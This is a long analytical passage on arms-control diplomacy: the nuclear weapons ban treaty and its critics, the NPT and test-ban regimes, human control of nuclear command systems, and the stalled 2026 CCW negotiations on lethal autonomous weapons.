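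Dalaqua (2013), in *Securing our Survival (SOS)*, analyses the campaign to abolish nuclear weapons as an attempt at macrosecuritization. She studied campaigners' speeches and papers at UN and Non-Proliferation Treaty meetings from 1997 to 2010. The campaigners said that the existence of nuclear weapons, in anyone's hands, threatened humanity's survival and that only abolition would remove the threat. They always described the matter as urgent, and one speaker warned in 2010 that the world "does not have the luxury of too much more time". They also argued that deterrence, the threat to answer an attack with a nuclear strike, gave only an illusion of security.

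Campaigners had little access to the audience that mattered most, the political leaders and diplomats who could open negotiations. At Non-Proliferation Treaty meetings, campaigners usually had one three-hour session, which tended to end before anyone could discuss what they had said. Still, 28 countries mentioned the convention at the treaty's 2010 review, and the final document acknowledged the idea for the first time. Dalaqua concludes that the language of threat gave campaigners a loud voice but did not bring disarmament. Her material comes mostly from the campaigners, so it is better evidence of what they claimed than of how governments received those claims.

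Some of the new interest came from people with much more authority. In 2007 four American statesmen, including Henry Kissinger, called for a world free of nuclear weapons, and President Obama did the same in Prague in 2009. He said that a nuclear attack could endanger "our ultimate survival". But he also promised to keep an effective arsenal as long as other countries had one, so he presented nuclear weapons as both a threat to everyone and a protection for Americans.

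### The humanitarian conferences

*The Diplomacy of Resistance* (Ritchie and Egeland, 2018) traces a different approach to a series of lunches in 2009 and 2010 among people who had worked on the cluster munitions ban. They had come to doubt that a technical solution or a diplomatic bargain would achieve much while governments regarded nuclear weapons as legitimate, even prestigious. They wanted to change that opinion first, by talking about what the weapons do to people.

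Norway hosted a conference on the subject in Oslo in 2013, and Mexico and Austria each hosted one in 2014. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises jointly stayed away from Oslo, but the United States and Britain attended the last conference, in Vienna. Relief agencies explained that nobody could give adequate help after a nuclear explosion in a populated area. Austria pledged to work to "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" the weapons, and 127 countries eventually endorsed the pledge.

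The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), founded in 2007 on the model of the landmine campaign, at first promoted the convention and was still doing so in August 2010, according to a strategy paper cited by Borrie, Spies and Wan. By 2014 many campaigners and several governments preferred a short treaty that could go ahead without the nuclear powers. In 2016 a UN working group considered this option alongside a full convention, a set of linked agreements and a series of smaller steps favoured by American allies. The group recommended negotiating a ban, and on 7 July 2017 a UN conference adopted one with 122 votes in favour. The Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained.

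The new strategy depended on persuading states without nuclear weapons. A majority of these states could adopt a ban, whereas a convention could succeed only if the nuclear powers accepted that their own weapons were an intolerable danger. The campaigners still argued that nuclear weapons threatened human survival, a concern that appears in the treaty's preamble, but they combined this argument with evidence about injuries, radiation and relief work.

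### What the ban requires and how it is meant to work

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids its parties to develop, test, produce, possess, transfer or use nuclear weapons, to host another country's, or to help anyone else do these things. It also forbids threatening to use them, which rules out deterrence. Parties must help victims of nuclear use and testing, and must clean up contaminated land. The cluster munitions treaty imposes similar duties.

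A nuclear-armed state can join in two ways. It can destroy its weapons first and then let inspectors confirm this, as South Africa did when it gave up its small arsenal around 1990. Or it can join while it still has them, take them out of operation at once and destroy them on an agreed timetable. In 2022 the parties agreed to allow at most ten years for destroying the weapons, with a possible extension.

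Nobody expected the nuclear powers to join the treaty soon. Supporters hope it will strengthen the stigma against nuclear weapons until their owners no longer find them worth keeping. Banks could refuse to finance manufacturers, voters in allied countries could object to hosting American bombs, and officials could come to see the weapons as an embarrassment. The political scientist Adam Bower's research on landmines encourages this hope, since he found that powerful states outside the mine treaty had changed both their behaviour and how they justified it.

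### Objections and replies

The comparison with landmines is weakest where governments dispute the norm. Considine (2019), in *Contests of legitimacy and value*, points out that states outside the mine treaty seldom defended mines as legitimate. By contrast, the United States, Britain and France announced on the day the nuclear ban was adopted that they would never join it. No NATO member has joined, and Norway, which had hosted the first humanitarian conference, did not attend the negotiations. The United States therefore faces much less of the pressure from allies that seems to have influenced its policy on cluster munitions.

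Critics also say that the treaty ignores the security problems that lead states to want nuclear weapons. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, replied in November 2026 that rising tension makes elimination more urgent, according to Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026). He offered his own country as an example, but South Africa disarmed as the Cold War and the fighting on its borders were ending, so its experience is weak evidence about a country that expects an invasion.

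There is a deeper disagreement about what disarmament is for. The historian Lawrence Freedman, whom Considine discusses, regards it as one way of preventing nuclear war, alongside deterrence, non-proliferation and the custom of not using the weapons. On this view, whether abolition would be safer depends on how reliable deterrence is. The eighty years without nuclear war since Nagasaki cannot settle that question, because war could easily have been avoided for that long even if there was a small risk of it each year.

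The treaty provides for an international authority to verify the destruction of weapons but does not create one. It also does not require all parties to accept the stricter inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) developed after Iraq hid a nuclear programme from it before 1991. Supporters answer that they could hardly design inspections of arsenals without the countries that own the weapons, and that parties can add the details later. This is reasonable for a treaty meant to stigmatize nuclear weapons, but it postpones what may be the hardest part. Coe and Vaynman argue that a limit of zero needs especially close monitoring.

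Another objection is that stigma works mainly on democracies. Campaigners can lobby members of parliament in London and criticise banks in Paris, but they have few such opportunities in Moscow, Beijing or Pyongyang. If the strategy worked, it might therefore disarm some countries and leave their rivals armed. Supporters reply that the treaty makes the same demands of everyone and allows rivals to negotiate their disarmament together. No democracy has given up a nuclear weapon because of the treaty, so this imbalance has not arisen, but only because the strategy has not yet worked.

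Opponents of the ban warn that a government could escape some inspections by leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and claiming that its membership of the ban was enough. No state has done so. Supporters see the ban as a way to carry out the older treaty's promise of disarmament.

### Why more stigma may not reduce the weapon's value

Considine observed the final negotiations of the nuclear ban treaty in 2017 and interviewed campaigners. She accepts that the ban can increase the stigma against nuclear weapons, but doubts that this will make governments give them up. Campaigners treat the weapon as the problem and reason that if it is unacceptable, owning it must be too. This approach worked for landmines, which armies had regarded as ordinary equipment and valued because they could use them.

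Governments already treat nuclear weapons as exceptional. The states that have them say they hope never to use them and value them as a deterrent. A stigma against use can therefore coexist with prestige for possession, and may even add to it by suggesting that these weapons are unlike all others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also recognises five countries as nuclear powers, and they cite this status as proof that their arsenals are legitimate. No treaty had given any country a similar status for landmines before they were banned.

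Two disputes in 2017 showed how hard it was for the ban's supporters to break with these ideas. An early draft said the ban did not affect states' "rights and obligations" under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brazil, Mexico and others objected that this could give the older treaty priority. The final text protects existing obligations only where they are consistent with the ban, so Sweden, Switzerland and others complained that the ban might now take priority. Austria, Brazil and South Africa defended the wording but insisted that the two treaties complemented each other.

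The other dispute was about a clause that lets a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" endanger its "supreme interests". Several delegations wanted to delete it, and the Palestinian delegation noted that nuclear powers justify their arsenals in similar terms. Egypt, Iran and Sweden defended it as a matter of sovereign rights, and it stayed. The clause implies that a country might have good reason to want the weapon. But the biological and chemical conventions contain similar clauses, and the stigma against those weapons is stronger, so the clause cannot do much harm by itself. Considine's point about deterrence is more serious because it concerns a real difference between nuclear weapons and the weapons states had banned before.

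Considine suggests that the ban's supporters may have to challenge the Non-Proliferation Treaty more openly, for instance by participating less in its conferences. This could make the five powers' status look less legitimate, but it would be a serious mistake if that treaty keeps more countries from building nuclear weapons.

### Would the public refuse to use nuclear weapons?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this partly to a "nuclear taboo", a shared belief that using one would be wrong in itself. T. V. Paul instead describes a "tradition" of non-use, which rests more on reputation and fear of the consequences. The difference matters for the ban because people who oppose nuclear use only for its consequences might accept it if they expected different ones.

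In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this on the American public. Respondents read an invented news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a laboratory in Syria. The United States could destroy the laboratory with a conventional or a nuclear strike, and the story gave similar civilian death tolls for both. The researchers randomly varied the conventional strike's chance of success but kept the nuclear strike's at 90 per cent.

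When both strikes had the same chance of success, about 19 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear one. The share rose to about 39 per cent when the conventional strike had a 70 per cent chance, and to about 51 per cent when it had a 45 per cent chance. Those who opposed nuclear use mostly worried about setting a precedent that might lead others to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

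In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino asked respondents to imagine a stalled war with Iran in which invading Tehran would kill 20,000 more American soldiers. The president could instead drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to force Iran to surrender. About 56 per cent of respondents preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 per cent still did when it would kill two million.

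These results are hard to reconcile with a strong taboo among the public. But the survey scenarios told people exactly what each option would achieve and left out nuclear retaliation, while presidents can rarely be sure of the outcome or of avoiding retaliation. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran experiment in 2020 and found less support for the bombing when the survey prompted people to think about the law of war. Tannenwald's theory also relies heavily on what officials believed, which a survey of the public cannot test. For the ban treaty, the experiments mainly suggest that campaigners should not count on voters to restrain a government that claims a nuclear strike would save its soldiers.

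### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Most of the narrower measures ask nuclear-armed states to give up less than the ban does.

| Measure | What it asks of nuclear-armed states | How others can check | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The five recognised powers must negotiate disarmament but may keep their weapons meanwhile | IAEA inspections of states without nuclear weapons | In force; India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
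| Comprehensive test ban (1996) | No nuclear explosions | Worldwide sensors; on-site inspections only once in force | Widely observed, not in force |
| Ban on producing fissile material (proposed 1993) | No new plutonium or highly enriched uranium for weapons | Inspection of enrichment and reprocessing plants | Negotiations have not started |
| Human control of nuclear use | No delegation of the decision to a machine | No agreed method | Political pledges and a UN resolution |

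In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty may be part of the reason, but the states that joined may have been those that never wanted the bomb. Jana von Stein raised this problem of self-selection about treaties in general.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the two explanations in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each country's record of ratifying other treaties to estimate how willing it was to make such commitments, then compared parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty with similarly willing countries that had not joined. Parties were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This makes it harder to argue that the treaty only attracts countries that would not have pursued them anyway, but a general willingness to sign treaties may not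 reveal a secret interest in the bomb. Few countries have ever sought one, so the result also depends heavily on a handful of cases.

The treaty meets two conditions that the ban does not: the superpowers supported it, and inspectors could check compliance. Buzan and Wæver consider it the clearest success of the campaign to present nuclear weapons as a threat to humanity, although the superpowers had good reasons of their own to stop others from getting the bomb.

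The weakness of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is that its promise to disarm has no deadline. The 2026 review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused to be singled out and wanted the conference to condemn American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites that were under international safeguards. The president of the conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the draft to a decision because he saw there was no consensus.

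Goodman (2026) concludes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes, which also caused the failures of 2015 and 2022. The draft text had also lost much of its content in other areas. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), negotiators had removed any expression of concern about North Korea's programme and a direct call on the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START.

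The treaty remains in force without a final document, and its inspections do not depend on one. The attacks on Iran may do more lasting damage. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026) reports that the IAEA has lost continuous knowledge of Iran's enriched uranium, while Iran says the war made inspections impossible. Other governments may conclude that accepting inspectors does not protect a country from attack, which is the fear that Coe and Vaynman's theory describes.

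### A test ban that is not in force

The first test ban, in 1963, followed public alarm about radioactive fallout. It covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from outside. It left out underground tests partly because the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Both countries then continued testing underground.

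Negotiators drafted a complete ban on nuclear tests in Geneva in the 1990s. India blocked consensus there in 1996, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty can enter into force only when 44 named countries with nuclear technology have ratified it, so any one of them can still block it. Nine ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Israel, Egypt and Iran have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

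The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, but it has had more effect than many treaties that have. Countries carried out over 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996, and have carried out about ten since then. Only North Korea is known to have tested in this century. A network of some 300 stations monitors the ground, the oceans and the air for explosions, and it detected all six North Korean tests.

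A realist would say that the main nuclear powers stopped testing because they had learnt enough. This explains American restraint well, since the United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests and could study its weapons with computers and laboratory experiments. But China had tested only 45 times and India only a few, and both could have gained from further tests. They probably held back partly because a test would have brought sanctions or condemnation and given rivals an excuse to resume testing.

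That restraint is now less secure. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary later said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, ordered officials to prepare proposals for possible Russian tests. In February 2026 an American official accused China of a small secret test in 2020, but the organisation that runs the monitoring network said it had recorded nothing consistent with one. In May the draft at the Non-Proliferation Treaty review still described a return to testing as a risk. If one great power resumed testing, the others would have an obvious reason to follow, and no treaty in force forbids underground tests altogether, though a 1974 agreement limits American and Russian ones to 150 kilotons.

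### The material for bombs

Every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to end the production of both for weapons. The task fell to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, whose 65 members decide by consensus. It agreed on a negotiating mandate in 1995 and a programme of work in 2009, but could not agree on how to carry out the programme.

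Pakistan has been the main obstacle since then. A ban on new production would not affect existing stocks of fissile material, and Pakistan believes that India has more and could increase its lead by using imported fuel in civilian reactors. Pakistan therefore wants the treaty to cover existing stocks, which other nuclear powers oppose. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have declared that they no longer produce fissile material for weapons. They have far more than they need, so they would give up little, while Pakistan would have to accept a permanent disadvantage.

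Supporters of a ban on producing fissile material could negotiate outside the Conference on Disarmament and adopt a treaty by majority vote. But a treaty without Pakistan and India would mostly bind countries that have already stopped production or never started. Hardly anyone presents this production as a threat to humanity, and doing so would probably not change Pakistan's position, because Pakistan is concerned with its own survival against India.

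### The ban treaty's first review

New START, which covered the two countries that hold about 90 per cent of the world's warheads, expired in February 2026. The first review conference of the ban treaty opened in New York on 30 November and was due to end on 4 December. Participants were to negotiate an action plan for the next five years, UA.News reported. In a message quoted in allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told them that eliminating nuclear weapons was "the only guarantee" against their further use.

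Even without the nuclear powers, the parties can help survivors of nuclear testing, study how to clean up former test sites in countries such as Kazakhstan, and develop methods for verifying disarmament. They can also recruit more members, although another member without nuclear weapons adds little unless it hosts them or relies on an ally's for protection. Nine years after the treaty's adoption, nuclear weapons have become more prominent in military doctrine, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said when the conference opened. The war in Ukraine and rivalry with China explain much of this, so it does not prove that the treaty has had no effect, but the nuclear-armed states have not begun to devalue their weapons as expected.

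### Keeping humans in control of nuclear use

Delegates at the review also raised the use of artificial intelligence in nuclear command and control, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. Command and control systems collect warnings of an attack, help leaders judge them and transmit launch orders. Parts of these systems were automated before modern AI. In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. The Soviet Union also built a system called Perimeter to transmit launch orders if a strike had killed its leaders, though officers were apparently still involved in the last step.

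The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of all actions critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China jointly affirmed that humans should control that decision. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the subject in late 2025, but the United States and Russia were among those that voted against it.

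Governments give up little by making these pledges, because few leaders want a machine to start a nuclear war for them. A government might still be tempted to automate the decision if it feared that a first strike would leave no time for a human to make it. Outsiders cannot verify the pledges because they would have to inspect some of a country's most secret software, which could also reveal how to disable its deterrent.

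A larger gap in the wording is that a president can be formally in control but have little basis for disagreeing with a computer. This may happen when the president has six minutes to decide and sees only what the computer has selected and ranked. Petrov could doubt the satellites because he knew the system was new and thought a real attack would involve more than five missiles. A useful rule would therefore have to cover the warnings and advice that reach a leader as well as the final order. The three Western powers' promise mentions actions that inform the decision, but the statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself.

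## Why have autonomous weapons not been banned?

Leaders can promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons while giving up little, but many armies want conventional weapons that can find and attack targets on their own. Members of the CCW have discussed such weapons since 2014, and about 100 states now support binding rules. In November 2026 the members agreed only to work for two more years on an "instrument" that may or may not be legally binding.

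### What campaigners want to prohibit

The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as Anews, a Turkish news service, points out. A drone flown by remote control is not autonomous, and some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence.

Few people propose banning all autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants a treaty to prohibit systems that target people and systems that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. According to Anews, the ICRC would similarly ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target humans. Under either proposal, a drone that hunted for people carrying rifles would be illegal, but a warship could presumably keep a gun that automatically shoots down missiles. Such a treaty would therefore combine a prohibition with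 rules of use, which have a worse record in war than prohibitions.

### Banning a function

Autonomy is harder for an inspector to recognise than an anti-personnel mine, because an autonomous drone may look exactly like one that a pilot controls. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, describe autonomy as a function that engineers will soon be able to add to almost any weapon. It also comes in degrees, and the same system may carry out some tasks alone while its crew handles others.

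Early CCW discussions touched on whether a machine could have something like free will. Delegates later settled on a more practical definition of autonomy from American military doctrine, based on two "critical functions", selecting a target and attacking it. This definition covers many more weapons than the ones that worry campaigners. Some defence systems have fired at incoming missiles automatically for decades, and the Harpy, an Israeli drone, circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it. Even an anti-personnel mine explodes without anyone deciding to attack at that moment.

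Governments will not give up their missile defences, so a treaty must also specify how much human control is enough. Campaigners ask for "meaningful human control", a term introduced by the campaign group Article 36. An operator might approve every target, have ten seconds to cancel an attack that a computer has chosen, or only tell a drone which square kilometre to search. All three involve some control, but delegates who agree that control must be meaningful can still disagree about whether the last two qualify. As in Schelling's contrast between "no gas" and "some gas", a rule of "no autonomy" would be clearer than one of "enough control", which lets each army judge its own practice. But a ban on all autonomy would outlaw defences that armies rely on.

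The Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), by the lawyer Natalie Nunn, recommends basing rules on what a system may do, regardless of what its makers call it. Nunn cites the CCW protocol on incendiary weapons, which covers only those "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people. Lawyers still argue about whether it covers munitions that burn people but have another official purpose. A rule about functions would avoid that loophole, but outsiders can observe a weapon's design more easily than what its software did during an attack.

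### Why the landmine campaign is a poor model

Rosert and Sauer compare the campaign against autonomous weapons with the successful efforts to ban blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. They examine how campaigners described each weapon, how they mobilised and lobbied others, and which forum they chose. Sauer writes as a sympathetic critic, since he belongs to a committee of academics that helped to start the opposition to autonomous weapons.

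| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel mines | Autonomous weapons, as of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Blinding is cruel | Mines maim civilians | "Killer robots", which is vivid but sounds futuristic |
| Typical injury | Blindness | Lost limbs | None |
| Legal basis | Rule against unnecessary suffering | Rule against indiscriminate harm | Human control, not yet an established rule |
| Leading governments | Sweden and France | Canada | No clear leader; 30 CCW parties supported a ban |
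| Forum | CCW | A separate process, after the CCW failed | CCW |

The campaign matched its predecessors in mobilising and lobbying. By May 2020 it included 160 organisations in 66 countries, among them Human Rights Watch, whose support had helped the earlier bans. Rosert and Sauer mainly criticise its message. The phrase "killer robots" attracted press coverage, often with a picture of the Terminator, but it also let governments dismiss the talks as speculation about the future. Campaigners also reused the argument against landmines that the weapon cannot tell soldiers from civilians, which will always be true of mines but might not be true of future software.

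Rosert and Sauer recommend three changes. Campaigners should argue mainly that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity. They should ask for a positive duty to keep weapons under human control, which would not require negotiators to define a forbidden category. And they should press the CCW to decide by majority vote, which its text allows, before they consider leaving it.

By September 2026 the text that CCW experts had agreed on affirmed the need for human control and judgement, in line with part of this advice. But nobody has persuaded the members to vote, and a vote would not oblige the United States or Russia to join the resulting protocol. Rosert and Sauer also thought that too few states supported a ban, and cited a theory that new norms spread quickly once about a third of states, including influential ones, accept them. More than a third of states now support binding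 rules, although some of them may want something weaker than a ban. Most major military powers still resist, so the small number of supporters was not the only obstacle.

Both earlier campaigns succeeded, but in both cases many governments also came to believe that they could do without the weapon, so the comparison cannot show that campaign strategy decided the outcomes. A better message about autonomous weapons might have brought in more states without changing the military reasons for keeping the weapons.

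### Arguments for and against a ban

Supporters of a ban say that machines cannot reliably distinguish a fighter from a civilian, or judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Defenders reply that autonomous weapons could be more precise than remotely operated ones and so reduce civilian harm. Whether either claim holds depends on the weapon and where it is used. A system that recognises warships at sea has a much easier task than one that looks for fighters in a city, where the enemy will also try to deceive it.

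Greater precision could also lead armies to attack more often. If each strike harmed half as many civilians but an army carried out three times as many strikes, total harm would rise by half. Reviewing the legality of each attack separately would not reveal this increase.

Another objection to autonomous weapons is that they make it harder to hold individuals accountable. If one kills civilians unlawfully, the commander may not have foreseen the attack, and the programmer may not have known where the weapon would be used. Existing law partly addresses this, since states remain responsible for their armed forces and commanders should not launch weapons whose effects they cannot limit. But courts would often struggle to convict an individual. Nunn suggests requiring armies to log what their systems do and to investigate civilian harm. That would answer much of the objection without a ban, provided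 that outsiders could see the logs.

According to the argument from dignity, a machine that selects people to kill treats them as objects, even if it never makes a mistake. Rosert and Sauer prefer this argument because technical progress cannot refute it. A sceptic can answer that killing people with an artillery shell is no more respectful. Defenders of the argument then have to reply that a human chose the shell's target and could have refused to fire. The argument is stronger against weapons that target people than against those that attack radars or missiles, so it fits the ban that campaigners now propose. But many people will find the distinction between a human and a machine choosing the target too abstract to outweigh a claim that the weapon saves soldiers' lives.

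Critics also fear that autonomous weapons could start an arms race, that opposing systems could react to each other faster than leaders can intervene, and that governments may go to war more readily when fewer of their own soldiers are at risk. Of all the critics' arguments, these warnings come closest to a securitizing move, but they can easily backfire. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, published an open letter that called autonomous weapons "the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms". That description also gives defence ministries a reason to want the weapons first. The speed that critics fear is another reason to adopt them, because an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not.

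The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, and some states argue that this makes a new treaty unnecessary. But the same general law covered gas and blinding lasers before states banned them, and under it each government judges its own weapons.

The objection about verification is harder to answer. After an attack, the wreckage of a drone may not reveal whether a person approved the target. Inspectors would need its software and records, but these could also reveal how it recognises targets and therefore how to fool it. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between transparency and security. The ban on blinding lasers has held without inspectors, but armies had little interest in that weapon.

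### What armies already use

Much military AI falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that Israel used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025. A system is not autonomous if an officer approves each strike, but an officer with a long list of targets and little time may approve almost all of them.

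In the war between Russia and Ukraine, software takes control of many drones for the last 500 metres. A pilot has usually chosen the target by then, and the drone can finish the attack even if the enemy jams its radio link. Letting the drone choose the target too is a fairly small step. Activists say that armed drones have already struck targets independently in a few instances but that no army has yet deployed such drones widely, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

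The harm caused by autonomy itself is difficult to measure. A UN report found that drone strikes caused more than 80 per cent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026, but that figure includes drones with and without autonomous functions. Campaigners against landmines could count amputees, but nobody can tell from a victim's wounds whether a weapon was operating autonomously.

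Autonomous weapons therefore have few of the features that help a ban succeed. They are useful, they cause no distinctive injury, and radio jamming makes remotely controlled weapons a weaker substitute. They are also getting cheaper. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute warns that individuals and criminal groups can buy or build some of them, which increases the number of people a ban would have to restrain.

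Public disapproval of autonomous weapons is the main factor favouring a ban. In a survey by the polling company Dynata and the Future of Life Institute, 94 per cent of British respondents supported a treaty to control the use of AI weapons. However, the institute campaigns for such a treaty, and respondents give up nothing by agreeing to "control". The surveys on nuclear strikes suggest that support could fall if people thought a ban would lead to more deaths among their own soldiers.

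### From expert meetings to an agreed text

A UN investigator of unlawful killings, Christof Heyns, brought the subject to the Human Rights Council in 2013. CCW members held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a formal group of government experts, which for years had authority only to discuss and report. In 2023 the members asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Netherlands chaired the work and circulated successive drafts from 2024. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that 42 states in September 2025, and 76 a year later, declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations.

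The experts finished on 5 September 2026. Their text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and restricts systems that cannot comply with the law of war. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what Russia, the United States and others had weakened or removed. The final version no longer mentions ethical considerations or how states design and develop the weapons. It also no longer requires that a system be predictable and reliable, that people can explain its decisions, or that investigators can trace them.

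Most of these changes came on the last day. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report for China's Xinhua agency, relays *The Washington Post*'s account of a closed meeting. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the amendments. One deleted clause would have required humans to review targets identified by an AI system. The Pentagon's 2023 directive contained similar safeguards, but President Trump ordered a revision in June 2026. American officials may have wanted to avoid committing internationally to rules they were about to change at home.

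In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that experts negotiate a protocol over 25 days in 2027 and submit a draft that year. They named no specific prohibitions but asked negotiators to build on the September text, according to Løvold (2026) in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Løvold writes for a newsletter of Lex International, a legal advocacy group that favours a treaty. Peru's ambassador, who was due to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable ending in 2028.

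On 29 October the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" (Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The full General Assembly votes later in a plenary session, and neither vote can bind the CCW. Governments that did not want a binding treaty could still vote in favour because the resolution called only for an "instrument".

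### The conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reported that diplomats had expected Russia to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The dispute forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings, and delegates did much of their bargaining behind closed doors, without campaigners. The conference never carried out its intended general review of the convention.

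A clear majority of states supported negotiating a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen wanted to finish within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened. On Friday afternoon, the draft called for a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone understood. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the wording was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions, and both were removed by half past three. Before five, the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

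The experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. A mandate to negotiate a protocol would have settled that question in advance. Under the current decision, the members can work for two years and produce voluntary guidelines, and any member can block the text, its legal status or both. Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" that keeps a treaty possible, while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity.

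Løvold blames both the United States and Russia, but *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's summary of a report in *The Guardian*, says that diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction and said the Americans had looked for a compromise. The Americans also said that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week. Both governments still opposed a binding mandate, and because Russia resisted one, the United States did not have to block it alone. Israel also opposed binding rules, but Russia and the United States led the effort to weaken the text.

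Antena 3 lists China, Iran and Ukraine among the states that supported or were open to a new protocol. It says Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement, but also that European and NATO states were open to a protocol. Some of these governments may have accepted negotiations while hoping for a weak result. Since 2018 China has appeared to favour a ban on use alone, which would let it keep developing the weapons.

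Campaigners were using more alarming language by then. Pope Leo XIV and many advocacy groups presented the issue as existential, and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch spoke of "existential dangers" in a joint appeal with other groups before the conference (Human Rights Watch (2026)). There is little sign that governments negotiated on that basis. The September text deals with compliance with the law of war, and in November delegates spent the last night arguing about which verbs to use. Most of them accepted that the weapons need rules, which is a much weaker position than accepting that they threaten humanity's survival.

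### A treaty outside the CCW

Supporters could now start negotiations outside the CCW, as Canada did for landmines and Norway for cluster munitions. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots named the General Assembly as a possible forum, where a majority could adopt a treaty. Some observers and former military officials also want states to be ready to leave the CCW, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). But by late November, no government had publicly invited others to separate negotiations. The seven states that proposed a protocol are the most obvious candidates to do so.

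A separate treaty would have a good chance of adoption, but the countries that make the most advanced systems might stay out. Some of the main producers of landmines joined the ban in 1997, but if Britain, France and Germany refused this time, the treaty would be more like the nuclear ban. It could still change behaviour if its members agreed neither to buy autonomous weapons that target people nor to allow their export. That would shrink the market, though manufacturers in countries outside the treaty could still sell to militias and to the armies of other non-members.

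Wartime restraint is the least likely result in the near future. Ukraine says it is open to a protocol, but it is fighting Russia, which rejects one. Ukraine has also already claimed to suspend its obligations under the mine treaty. An army under such pressure would probably keep a human in control only as long as that worked at least as well as autonomy.

Supporters of a treaty must decide whether to wait for the experts' recommendation in 2028. Waiting preserves some chance of a text that the United States and Russia accept, but it also gives armies two more years to buy autonomous weapons and train with them. Watts and Nunn find that states resist giving up a weapon once their forces depend on it.

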